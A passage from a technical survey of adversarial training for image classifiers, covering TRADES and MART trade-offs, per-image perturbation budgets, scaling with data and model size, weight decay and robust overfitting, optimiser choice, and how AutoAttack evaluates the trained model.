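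TRADES and MART both reduced the boundary error, but additional clean errors offset most of that reduction. Compared with standard training, TRADES lost 2.11 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.11 points of robust accuracy, while MART lost 4.34 and gained 1.13. MART has the smallest boundary error but is still the worst choice here, because TRADES is almost as robust and makes fewer clean errors.

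Standard training at 9.6/255 came within 0.1 points of TRADES in robust accuracy and had higher clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of standard training varied by ±1.20 points between runs, so this result doesn't prove that a larger budget is better. But it does show that changing only the budget can achieve most of the effect of TRADES at its usual setting. TRADES remains useful because adjusting $\beta$ gives a much wider range of trade-offs.

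Other training choices matter about as much as the loss function. Averaging the weights over training raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, more than switching to TRADES did.

### A separate budget for each image

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image, including those close to the decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Alignment* that GAIRAT and MAIL give these borderline images more weight, while MMA, HAT and TE weaken their perturbations or reduce their weight.

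Wang and colleagues tested this directly on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They defined a boundary image as one that the model classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, can push into another class. They did not perturb images that the model misclassified. They varied the perturbation either for boundary images alone or for the other correctly classified images alone.

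Reducing the perturbation of boundary images to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images severely damaged robustness. Full perturbations of boundary images therefore seem to lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the input and the network's internal representation. A simpler explanation is also possible. An image that fails at 0.8/255 is far from robust at 8/255, so training on its worst perturbation may be unlikely to make it robust. Either explanation would justify a smaller budget for these images.

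Their full method, RAAT, uses a reduced, fixed budget for boundary images and adds a consistency penalty called DICAR. For each image, DICAR works as follows:

1. Make two randomly augmented versions, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, for example with different crops.
2. Find an adversarial perturbation of each, giving $\dot x'$ and $\ddot x'$.
3. Blend the perturbed versions into $\lambda \dot x' + (1-\lambda)\ddot x'$, where $\lambda$ is now a blending weight between 0 and 1.
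4. Penalise the difference between the prediction for the blend and the same blend of the clean predictions, $\lambda f_\theta(\dot x) + (1-\lambda) f_\theta(\ddot x)$.

The aim is a network whose internal representation changes in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted label stays the same. Most consistency penalties instead push any change toward zero. Exact proportionality would make every layer linear along the path from the clean to the perturbed image. This resembles the local linearity that protects single-step training from collapse, so it might also make perturbations easier to find.

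Wang and colleagues report a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than four standard baselines and 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with three network designs. Their experiment with boundary images is the most useful for other training pipelines, because anyone can repeat it with a few lines of code. The 0.8/255 threshold that separates boundary images from the rest needs tuning, since they found that this division affects both clean and robust accuracy.

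### More data and larger networks

Additional data can improve clean and robust accuracy together, which changing the loss rarely does. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large web collection, labeled by an ordinary classifier, standard adversarial training rose from 84.85% to 90.93% clean accuracy and from 50.80% to 58.41% robust accuracy. With the same data, TRADES reached 88.36% clean and 59.45% robust accuracy, and MART reached 90.45% and 58.25%. MART thus lost its advantage over standard training, while TRADES was still about one point higher in robust accuracy but 2.6 points lower in clean accuracy.

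The quality of the extra images matters as well as their number. Gowal and colleagues selected images by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised them. Increasing the number from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy from 57.29% to 59.12%, but a million images gave only 58.89%, probably because the images added later fitted the ten classes less well. Drawing 70% rather than half of each batch from the extra images added another 0.95 points.

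Larger networks also help. Trained only on the original images, a 70-layer network with 267 million parameters reached 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.20% under AutoAttack. It used TRADES, weight averaging and a smooth activation function, so size accounts for only part of the improvement over the 28-layer network, which has 36 million parameters. Depth was a better use of compute than width. A 46-layer network was 0.96 points more robust than a wider 28-layer one that took about the same time to train.

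Bartoldson and colleagues took this further with synthetic images from generative models. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images and fitted a formula for the loss,

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images.

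The quality of the synthetic images also affects how best to use a larger compute budget. With good images, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.43. At ten times the compute, the best network is therefore 3.6 times as large and the best dataset 2.7 times as large. With the poorest images, the best network was 5.4 times as large and the best dataset 1.9 times as large, because adding poor images helps less.

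Their best model was trained on 300 million synthetic images using TRADES, a loss from 2019, with $\beta = 5$, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. On RobustBench, it beats the 75.28% entry once the adapted attack is counted. Much of the progress since 2020 has therefore come from data and compute.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. This matches the estimate of human performance on attacked images. Reaching 90% with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs. This figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the training runs, but scaling alone would be impractical even if the error were large.

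### Tracing the curve and choosing a point

A single trained model shows one possible trade-off. To compare several, vary $\beta$ and keep everything else fixed, including weight decay, which affects both accuracies. The following plan is for CIFAR-10:

```
fix the network, data, budget, search, weight decay and epochs
hold out 5,000 training images: 1,000 for selection,
                                4,000 for comparison

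for beta in 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8:
    for two random seeds:
        train with TRADES and weight averaging
        keep the weights with the highest PGD-40 accuracy
            on the 1,000 selection images
        on the 4,000 comparison images, log
            clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack

add two runs each of standard training at 8/255 and 9.6/255
average the results over seeds
discard every setting that another beats on both accuracies
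```

On 4,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing two models image by image is more precise. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points. Models trained with neighbouring values of $\beta$ can differ in accuracy by less than that, so a finer grid would not be useful.

A small network can narrow the range of $\beta$ to try, but the final value shouldn't be chosen on it alone. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 on ResNet-18 gained only 1.1 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while the larger network gained two points for each point lost up to $\beta=6$. Tuning on the small network would therefore suggest too low a value for the larger one.

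Choosing a point requires a judgement about how much errors under attack matter. Let $q$ be their share of the total importance, and maximise

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

Raising $\beta$ is worthwhile as long as robust accuracy rises by more than $(1-q)/q$ points for each point of clean accuracy lost. In the ResNet-18 results above, when $q=0.5$, the gain must exceed one point and the best value is $\beta=3$, although $\beta=2$ is practically as good. When $q=0.25$, the gain must exceed three points and the best value in the table is $\beta=0.2$.

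The share $q$ depends on how harmful each kind of error is as well as on how common attacks are. Yang and colleagues point out that most inputs a deployed system receives are natural. If 1% of inputs are attacks and an error on them is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, $q$ is still about 0.5. If both errors are equally harmful, $q$ is 0.01, and adversarial training is hard to justify at any $\beta$.

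When nobody can estimate the harm from errors on clean and attacked images, developers can set a minimum clean accuracy that users would accept and choose the most robust model that meets it. If no model does, they should try more data or a larger network before reducing the perturbation budget, because a smaller budget changes the threat the model is supposed to withstand. After choosing a setting, they should measure both accuracies once on the untouched test images, since the best score from many runs is usually partly luck.

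## Setting weight decay and dealing with robust overfitting

The plan for comparing values of $\beta$ kept weight decay fixed because a small change in weight decay can affect robust accuracy more than switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES. Weight decay also influences robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. Early stopping limits this decline, but the best checkpoint's robustness still depends on weight decay.

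### When robust overfitting starts

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop and then fell to 48.6%. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so it would not have revealed the overfitting on its own.

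The same thing happened on other datasets. In the table, "best" is the highest robust accuracy in any epoch and "last" is the average over the final five epochs, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best | Last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | maximum, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
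| CIFAR-100 | maximum, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | maximum, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet run started from an already trained public model, and its accuracy varied by almost nine points over the last five epochs. Its best value may therefore be partly due to chance, but a fall of 22.8 points is too large to be noise alone.

Robust overfitting can begin without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, robust accuracy started to decline before the first drop, probably because training began at a lower learning rate. Smoother schedules did not prevent the decline, and their best checkpoints were less robust than those from a schedule with a single sharp drop. Wider networks were more robust throughout, but robust accuracy still fell by seven points in a network of twice the width.

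*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that robust overfitting is more severe at large perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because a network with robust overfitting withstands attacks on the images it was trained on. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the best and last checkpoints on test images and found that the model had lost robustness on many images whose clean versions it still classified correctly. It attributes this to the model memorising noise in the training images, which distorts the decision boundary. Other researchers blame wrong or ambiguous labels, and Robey and colleagues blame the surrogate loss, as discussed with BETA.

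### Early stopping and the alternatives

Early stopping means choosing the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and obtained a ResNet-18 with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Using the test set to choose the checkpoint would have given 53.3%, so a small held-out set is enough.

They then tested whether regularisation could replace early stopping, tuning each method separately. The methods included cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They also tried adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

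| Method | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 81.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 84.6 | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 85.1 | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 83.6 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 81.0 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra data | 82.8 | 59.8 | 52.9 |

For early stopping, the last column shows the checkpoint selected using the held-out images. The final value for the $\ell_2$ penalty is uncertain because the appendix gives 48.6% but also gives a fall of 8.8 points, which matches a final value of 44.8%.

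None of the methods reached 53.1% at the end of training. Combining a regulariser with early stopping also added little, except with extra data, which raised the best checkpoint by more than six points. Early stopping still mattered with extra data because robust accuracy varied by almost ten points across epochs, even after training had converged.

The experiment tried weight decay values from 0.0005 upwards, mostly spaced by factors of ten, so it could not reveal the harm from the smaller values that many researchers were using at the time. These results therefore don't show that weight decay is unimportant.

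### How weight decay acts in a deep network

For a linear model, the dual norm of the weights determines how much an attack can lower the margin. Weight decay works less directly in a deep network, where its effect depends on whether normalisation follows the layer.

#### The scale of the scores

In a ten-layer ReLU network with no biases or normalisation, shrinking every weight by 5% multiplies all the scores by $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ at every input, clean or perturbed. No prediction changes, so worst-case accuracy stays the same, but the loss changes. In a two-class problem, the loss on an image with a worst-case margin of 2 rises from 0.127 to 0.264.

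The scale affects robustness indirectly, by changing which images influence the weight update. With logistic loss, an image with worst-case margin $m$ is weighted by $1/(1+e^m)$ in the gradient. An easy image with a margin of 4 therefore gets a weight of about 0.018, while a hard one with a margin of −0.5 gets about 0.62.

| Scale of the scores | Strength, easy image | Strength, hard image | Ratio |
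|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.562 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.622 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.000006 | 0.818 | 133,000 |

When the scale is large, the loss on easy images saturates and the update depends almost entirely on images that the network still gets wrong. Some of these will be mislabelled or atypical, and fitting them bends the decision boundary around individual training images. Limiting the scale keeps the easy images contributing to the update. This plausibly links weight decay to robust overfitting and fits the explanations based on noise, but it does not prove the cause.

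Saturation can also interfere with the search, even when it uses sign steps. In single-precision arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its score leads by about 17. The part of the gradient that would lower the correct class's score then becomes zero, and the search may move in a poor direction.

#### Layers followed by normalisation

Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in the layer before it, as the failed attempts to prevent catastrophic overfitting with weight decay illustrated. Decay still matters in such a layer because it changes how far each update turns the weight vector $w$:

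1. Since rescaling $w$ leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is at right angles to $w$. Doubling $w$ halves the gradient, so its length is $G/\|w\|$ for some $G$ that does not depend on the scale.
2. An update with learning rate $\eta$ therefore turns $w$ through an angle of about $\eta G/\|w\|^2$. The effective learning rate is $\eta/\|w\|^2$, and it rises as the weights shrink.
3. Steps at right angles lengthen $w$, adding $\eta^2G^2/\|w\|^2$ to its squared length. Decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. When these two amounts balance, the angle per update is $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$.

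With $\eta = 0.1$, the angle is 0.0100 radians for $\lambda = 0.0005$ and 0.0045 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. Cutting the decay to a fifth has the same long-run effect on these layers as cutting the learning rate to a fifth. This calculation ignores momentum and assumes $G$ stays constant, so it is only a guide, but it suggests why weak decay might bring on robust overfitting earlier, since a drop in the learning rate often does too.

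In a typical residual network, normalisation follows most convolutions but not the final linear layer. Weight decay therefore limits the scale of the scores mainly through that layer, and through the scale parameters of the normalisation layers if it applies to them. Rice and colleagues recommend excluding those parameters and the biases from decay. Two codebases with the same $\lambda$ can differ in whether they do this.

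### Small differences in weight decay

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the weight decay settings of 21 methods tested on CIFAR-10. Four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. They then trained wide 34-layer networks with each value, using PGD and a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracies in per cent at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

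| Weight decay | Clean, width 10 | AutoAttack, width 10 | Clean, width 20 | AutoAttack, width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 46.43 | 86.21 | 47.58 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 | 86.73 | 49.03 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 | 86.97 | 53.26 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy by more than five points in both networks but changed clean accuracy by less than one point. Tuning weight decay on clean accuracy would therefore miss nearly all of the benefit. With smaller values, the networks learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began did not close the gap in robust accuracy, so weight decay does more than delay overfitting.

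#### How unequal settings distort comparisons

The same experiments show that unequal weight decay can reverse a comparison between training methods. The next table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES minus that of PGD training, in percentage points, for the width-10 network.

| | TRADES, decay 0.0002 | TRADES, decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, decay 0.0002 | +2.22 | +5.11 |
| PGD, decay 0.0005 | −1.25 | +1.64 |

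TRADES is about two points ahead of PGD when both use the same weight decay, but unequal decay can make it appear five points better or more than a point worse. This mismatch occurred in practice, since the original TRADES code used 0.0002 while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD.

Early stopping also distorted comparisons. The TRADES code ended training one epoch after the learning rate dropped, while most other methods ran to the end. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early too, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with 56.6% for TRADES with the same architecture and 20-step attack.

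The batch normalisation mode has a smaller effect. Pang and colleagues ran the search for adversarial examples in evaluation mode instead of training mode on six architectures, which raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points. They recommend evaluation mode, a weight decay of 0.0005 and possibly mild label smoothing.

The best decay also depends on the network. With some activation functions, including ELU and tanh, a decay of 0.0005 made the models much worse, and Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 instead.

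#### What the theory says about weight norms

Learning theory gives another reason to limit the weights. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, bound the difference between the robust loss on new data and on the training data. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can match random signs attached to the training examples. For a fully connected network with $l$ layers, at most $h$ units per layer and $n$ training examples, they prove that the complexity of the exact worst-case loss is at most of order

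$$h\,P\,(B+\epsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{l\log l}{n}}, \qquad P = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_l.$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the inputs, and $M_j$ limits the Frobenius norm of layer $j$ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Raising every $M_j$ by 10% in a ten-layer network multiplies the bound by 2.6, and offsetting that would take 6.7 times as much data.

The budget hardly matters in this formula. If $B = 1$ in the maximum norm, a budget of 8/255 raises the bound by only 3%. Unless the networks' weights are also larger, the bound can't explain why they generalise so much worse under attack.

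Xiao and colleagues found experimentally that the weight norm correlates positively with the robust generalisation gap. That supports trying stronger decay, but it doesn't show that shrinking the weights reduces the gap, since longer training could increase both. The theorem is also for networks without normalisation. With batch normalisation, rescaling the layer before it would change the product of norms without changing the function.

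### Adaptive weight decay

With a fixed $\lambda$, the balance between the loss gradient and the decay shifts during training. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, keep this balance roughly constant. At each update, they set

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|}, \qquad \bar\lambda_t = 0.1\,\bar\lambda_{t-1} + 0.9\,\lambda_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(g_t + \bar\lambda_t w_t),$$

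where $g_t$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy at the perturbed images and $w_t$ contains all the network's weights. With $\lambda_{\text{awd}} = 0.022$, the decay term is about 2.2% as long as the gradient. The code treats $\bar\lambda_t$ as a constant, so it needs no second derivatives and almost no extra computation.

A small example can serve as a unit test. Take $w = (3, 4)$, $g = (0.6, -0.8)$, $\eta = 0.1$ and an initial average of zero:

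1. The norms are 5 and 1, so $\lambda_t = 0.022 \times 1/5 = 0.0044$.
2. The average becomes $0.9 \times 0.0044 = 0.00396$.
3. The decay term is $0.00396 \times (3, 4) = (0.0119, 0.0158)$.
4. The new weights are $(2.9388, 4.0784)$.

If the next gradient has a norm of 0.5, the average falls to 0.0024. A fixed decay would make up a larger share of the update.

Ghiasi and colleagues argue that the rule penalises the weights more when the gradient is steep, which discourages overfitting, and less in flat regions. The calculation for normalised layers suggests another explanation. With the adaptive rule, the weights settle at a size where each update rotates them by an angle of about $2\lambda_{\text{awd}} = 0.044$, whatever the learning rate. As the learning rate falls, the weights shrink, so the effective learning rate stays higher than it would under fixed decay. This fits their findings that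 the trained weights are much smaller and that ordinary training becomes less sensitive to the learning rate.

#### Results against a tuned fixed value

They trained wide 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a ResNet-18 on SVHN. They searched for adversarial examples using PGD-7 with a budget of 8/255. They tried 17 values from 0.00005 to 0.005 for fixed weight decay, and nine values from 0.02 to 0.04 for the adaptive rule.

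| Dataset | Clean, fixed | AutoAttack, fixed | Clean, adaptive | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31 | 45.19 | 87.08 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15 | 22.53 | 61.39 | 27.15 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.87 | 16.73 | 48.46 | 19.74 |
| SVHN | 92.04 | 44.16 | 93.04 | 47.10 |

Clean and robust accuracy both improved on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the norm of the weights fell from 35.58 to 7.11. The gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.5 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 4.9 points at 8/255. Robust overfitting is also milder at small budgets, so the adaptive rule probably helps mainly by reducing it.

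#### How much of the gain is tuning?

The baseline is the weak point in the case for adaptive decay. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% robust accuracy with a fixed decay of 0.0005 on the same kind of network, slightly better than the adaptive result. Both studies used early stopping and trained for 200 epochs, but other parts of the setup differed.

| | Ghiasi and colleagues, fixed | Gowal and colleagues |
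|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.00089 | 0.0005 |
| Search during training | PGD-7 | PGD-10 |
| Attack for choosing the checkpoint | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
| Final attack | AutoAttack | MultiTargeted and AutoAttack's two PGD versions |
| Clean accuracy | 84.31% | 84.85% ± 1.20 |
| Robust accuracy | 45.19% | 50.80% ± 0.23 |

The difference in decay can't explain the gap, because 0.0005 was among the 17 values that Ghiasi and colleagues tried. Training with three fewer search steps probably accounts for little of it. Choosing checkpoints with PGD-3 is a more likely cause, since such a weak attack can favour the wrong epoch or decay. On SVHN, this method led to a fixed decay of 0.0000005, which is practically none.

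The learning-rate schedule is another likely cause. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, and Rice and colleagues had found that gradual schedules give a less robust best checkpoint than a sharp drop. The effect of training length also supports this explanation. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the fixed decay retuned for each length.

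| Epochs | Best fixed decay | Fixed | Adaptive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00158 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.00211 | 46.6 | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 0.00158 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| 300 | 0.00089 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 4.3 |

Fixed decay did worse the longer training ran, even with early stopping. At 50 epochs, the adaptive rule's advantage was only 1.5 points.

Ghiasi and colleagues also tested fixed and adaptive weight decay on CIFAR-100 with ASAM, an optimiser that searches for weights around which the loss stays low. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.55% with a fixed decay of 0.0005, 26.38% with the best fixed value from a new search, and 29.54% with the adaptive rule. Tuning the fixed value for ASAM therefore accounts for more than half of the adaptive rule's apparent gain over 0.0005.

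Most of the 4.84-point gain on CIFAR-10 probably reflects a baseline that overfits unusually badly. The adaptive rule is still useful because nearly the same $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ worked across budgets and training lengths, and its clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher than in the study by Gowal and colleagues. The rule is worth trying when the schedule is long or smooth. There is no good evidence that it would improve robust accuracy when training uses a sharp drop in the learning rate, early stopping and a fixed decay near 0.0005.

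### Weight averaging, weight perturbation and extra data

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, updated as $\bar w \leftarrow \tau\bar w + (1-\tau)w$ and used only for evaluation. With $\tau = 0.999$, the copy averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, or 2.6 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Averaging reduces the noise from individual updates without slowing training. It made models more robust in both comparisons described earlier and requires almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

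The weight average should normally not feed back into training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tried pulling the weights towards the average at every update, and even a moderate pull made training fail because it also undid useful progress.

Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second search, this time over the weights. After finding the perturbed images, it takes these steps:

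1. Find a small change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss at those images.
2. Compute the weight gradient at $w + v$.
3. Apply this gradient to the original weights $w$.

Training then favours weights around which the loss stays low. With PGD-10, the one extra forward and backward pass raises the computation by about 9%. In earlier results that Ghiasi and colleagues list for comparison, weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.46% to 53.08%. On CIFAR-100 it raised it only from 24.76% to 25.16%, and clean accuracy fell by five points. The listed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 57.55%, is probably a misprint, because it would mean that AutoAttack failed on 92% of the images the model classified correctly.

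Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses a similar step, and recent results suggest that it prevents robust overfitting in some networks. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with four optimisers and a weight decay of 0.0005. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Optimiser | Clean, best | Robust, best | Clean, last | Robust, last |
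|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.02 | 44.11 | 82.50 | 37.23 |
| AdamW | 69.92 | 42.47 | 72.39 | 41.38 |
| Muon | 83.16 | 46.71 | 85.96 | 43.81 |
| SAM | 80.53 | 46.08 | 81.84 | 46.20 |

Robust accuracy fell by almost seven points after the best checkpoint with SGD but did not fall with SAM. In a vision transformer, SAM also prevented the decline, but its best checkpoint was less robust than SGD's (28.08% versus 30.97%). Preventing robust overfitting is therefore not enough to make a model more robust.

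Extra data gives the largest gain in robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. The other methods mostly reduce the drop after that checkpoint or add a few points to the peak. If suitable images are available, adding them should take priority over fine-tuning the weight decay, although the best weight decay may then change.

### Optimisers and weight statistics

Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. On a ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues measured 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack with SGD, 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW. Adam and AdamW scale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

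Part of the difference may come from weight decay. AdamW multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The test used a learning rate of 0.0001. If it kept the default decay of 0.0005, decay alone would shrink the weights by only 0.2% over 100 epochs, compared with 86% for SGD with the same $\lambda$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The AdamW model may therefore have had almost no weight decay, and a fair test would tune $\lambda$ for each optimiser.

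Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's update as a matrix and sets all of its singular values to about 1, so that no direction dominates. Yan and colleagues prove that weight decay then limits the spectral norm of a layer, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\|W_t\|_2 \le \max\Big\{\|W_0\|_2,\; \frac{1+\bar\varepsilon}{\lambda}\Big\},$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is a small approximation error. At $\lambda = 0.0005$, this ceiling is about 2,000 per layer, which is far too high to certify robustness. It may not even affect training. For their transformers, the learning rate started at 0.001, so 39,100 updates could add at most about 39 to the norm. Yan and colleagues themselves describe the result as a structural property and not as a tight certificate.

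Their experiments are more informative, but the SGD baseline is weak. It reached only 44.11% robust accuracy, while Pang and colleagues got 52.19% under AutoAttack using SGD with the same architecture, weight decay and budget. One likely reason is the initial learning rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, ten times the usual value. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues found that starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the best robust accuracy by 4.3 points. Muon's 2.6-point lead over SGD is therefore not convincing evidence that it is better. On ImageNet, where the learning rates differed between optimisers, SGD's robust accuracy under max-norm attacks was about three points higher than Muon's.

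Models trained with Muon also overfit, particularly transformers. One transformer's robust accuracy fell from 30.36% at the best checkpoint to 19.93% at the last, so early stopping is just as necessary with Muon as with SGD.

Other work regularises the correlations between weights instead of their size. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as random variables and derives a bound on the robust error that depends on how strongly the weights are correlated. It estimates these correlations from the covariance of each layer's activations and penalises them. The paper reports that the penalty improves robustness, both alone and combined with other training methods, on convolutional networks and transformers. Because the penalty acts on correlations, it could complement weight decay, but comparisons should tune the decay both with and without it.

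### A tuning procedure

For PGD training on CIFAR-10 with SGD, a decay of 0.0005 is the best starting point. The following procedure checks the values around it, using the schedule of Pang and colleagues and the split of held-out images from the previous section:

```
fix the network, data, budget, search, loss and batch size
hold out 5,000 training images: 1,000 for selection,
                                4,000 for comparison
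learning rate: 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 5, 0.001 for 5

for lambda in 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002:
    train for all 110 epochs with weight averaging
    after every epoch:
        run PGD-10 on the 1,000 selection images
            and on 1,000 fixed training images
        log loss, accuracy and average margin for both sets
        keep the averaged weights with the highest
            accuracy on the selection images
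    run AutoAttack on the 4,000 comparison images

if the best lambda is at the end of the range, extend the range
repeat the best two values with a second random seed
```

These runs should include weight averaging because it may change which decay works best. They also have to use the full training length. On CIFAR-100, the best fixed decay that Ghiasi and colleagues found was 0.00211 for 50 epochs but 0.00028 for 300, so a value chosen from a short trial could be far too high for a long run.

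If the learning rate changes, keeping $\eta\lambda$ constant gives a reasonable first guess for the weight decay in the normalised layers, so halving the learning rate means doubling the decay. The final layer responds differently, so this value may need adjusting. A new optimiser, activation function or dataset needs a new search.

It makes sense to tune weight decay before $\beta$, since the wrong decay can lower robust accuracy with almost no gain in clean accuracy. The neighbouring decay values are worth checking again after choosing $\beta$.

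The logs usually show in which direction to move:

| Measurement | Too little decay | Too much decay |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, selection images | peaks early, then falls by several points | levels off at a low value without falling |
| Robust accuracy, training images | keeps rising, far above the selection images | almost the same as on the selection images |
| Loss at perturbed training images | keeps falling towards zero | stays high, near 2.30 in extreme cases |
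| Average margin | keeps growing late in training | stays small even on easy images |

Robust overfitting often shows in the loss on the selection images before it shows in robust accuracy. In Ghiasi and colleagues' experiments, the loss rose more clearly than robust accuracy fell. They also found that the best fixed weight decay still allowed some robust overfitting, while values large enough to eliminate it kept the network from fitting the data. The aim is therefore to find the most robust checkpoint, even if accuracy declines after it.

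A loss stuck near 2.30 can also mean that the network is too small or the learning rate unsuitable. Restarting with a tenth of the decay for a few epochs tests whether the decay is the cause. If the loss begins to fall, the decay was too strong.

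## Checking the trained model

The attack used in training is a poor test of the finished model, because training lowered the loss at the points this attack found. The loss can fall there because the model has learned to classify perturbed images correctly, or because the loss surface has changed so that the attack no longer finds the perturbations that cause errors. Accuracy under the training attack is high in both cases.

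Picking the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 adds to the bias, because it favours weights on which PGD-10 happens to fail. The final check therefore needs attacks that were not used in training or checkpoint selection. Even then, it gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and anyone who needs a proof has to compute certified accuracy instead.

### What each part of AutoAttack catches

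Croce and Hein blamed poor evaluations on badly chosen step sizes, the cross-entropy loss and a lack of variety among attacks. AutoAttack combines four attacks to address these problems, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

| Attack | How it searches | What it catches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | gradient steps that adjust their own size | robustness that depends on a badly chosen step size | 1 run of 100 steps |
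| Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | the same steps, towards one wrong class at a time | large output scales, overlooked classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the nearest misclassified point | errors that a search for high loss misses | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help | masked gradients | 5,000 queries |

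With ten classes, nine targets cover every wrong answer. On CIFAR-100, they cover only nine of 99.

A 100-step run of Auto-PGD works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and carry part of each move over into the next.
2. Review progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the last review left the step size unchanged.
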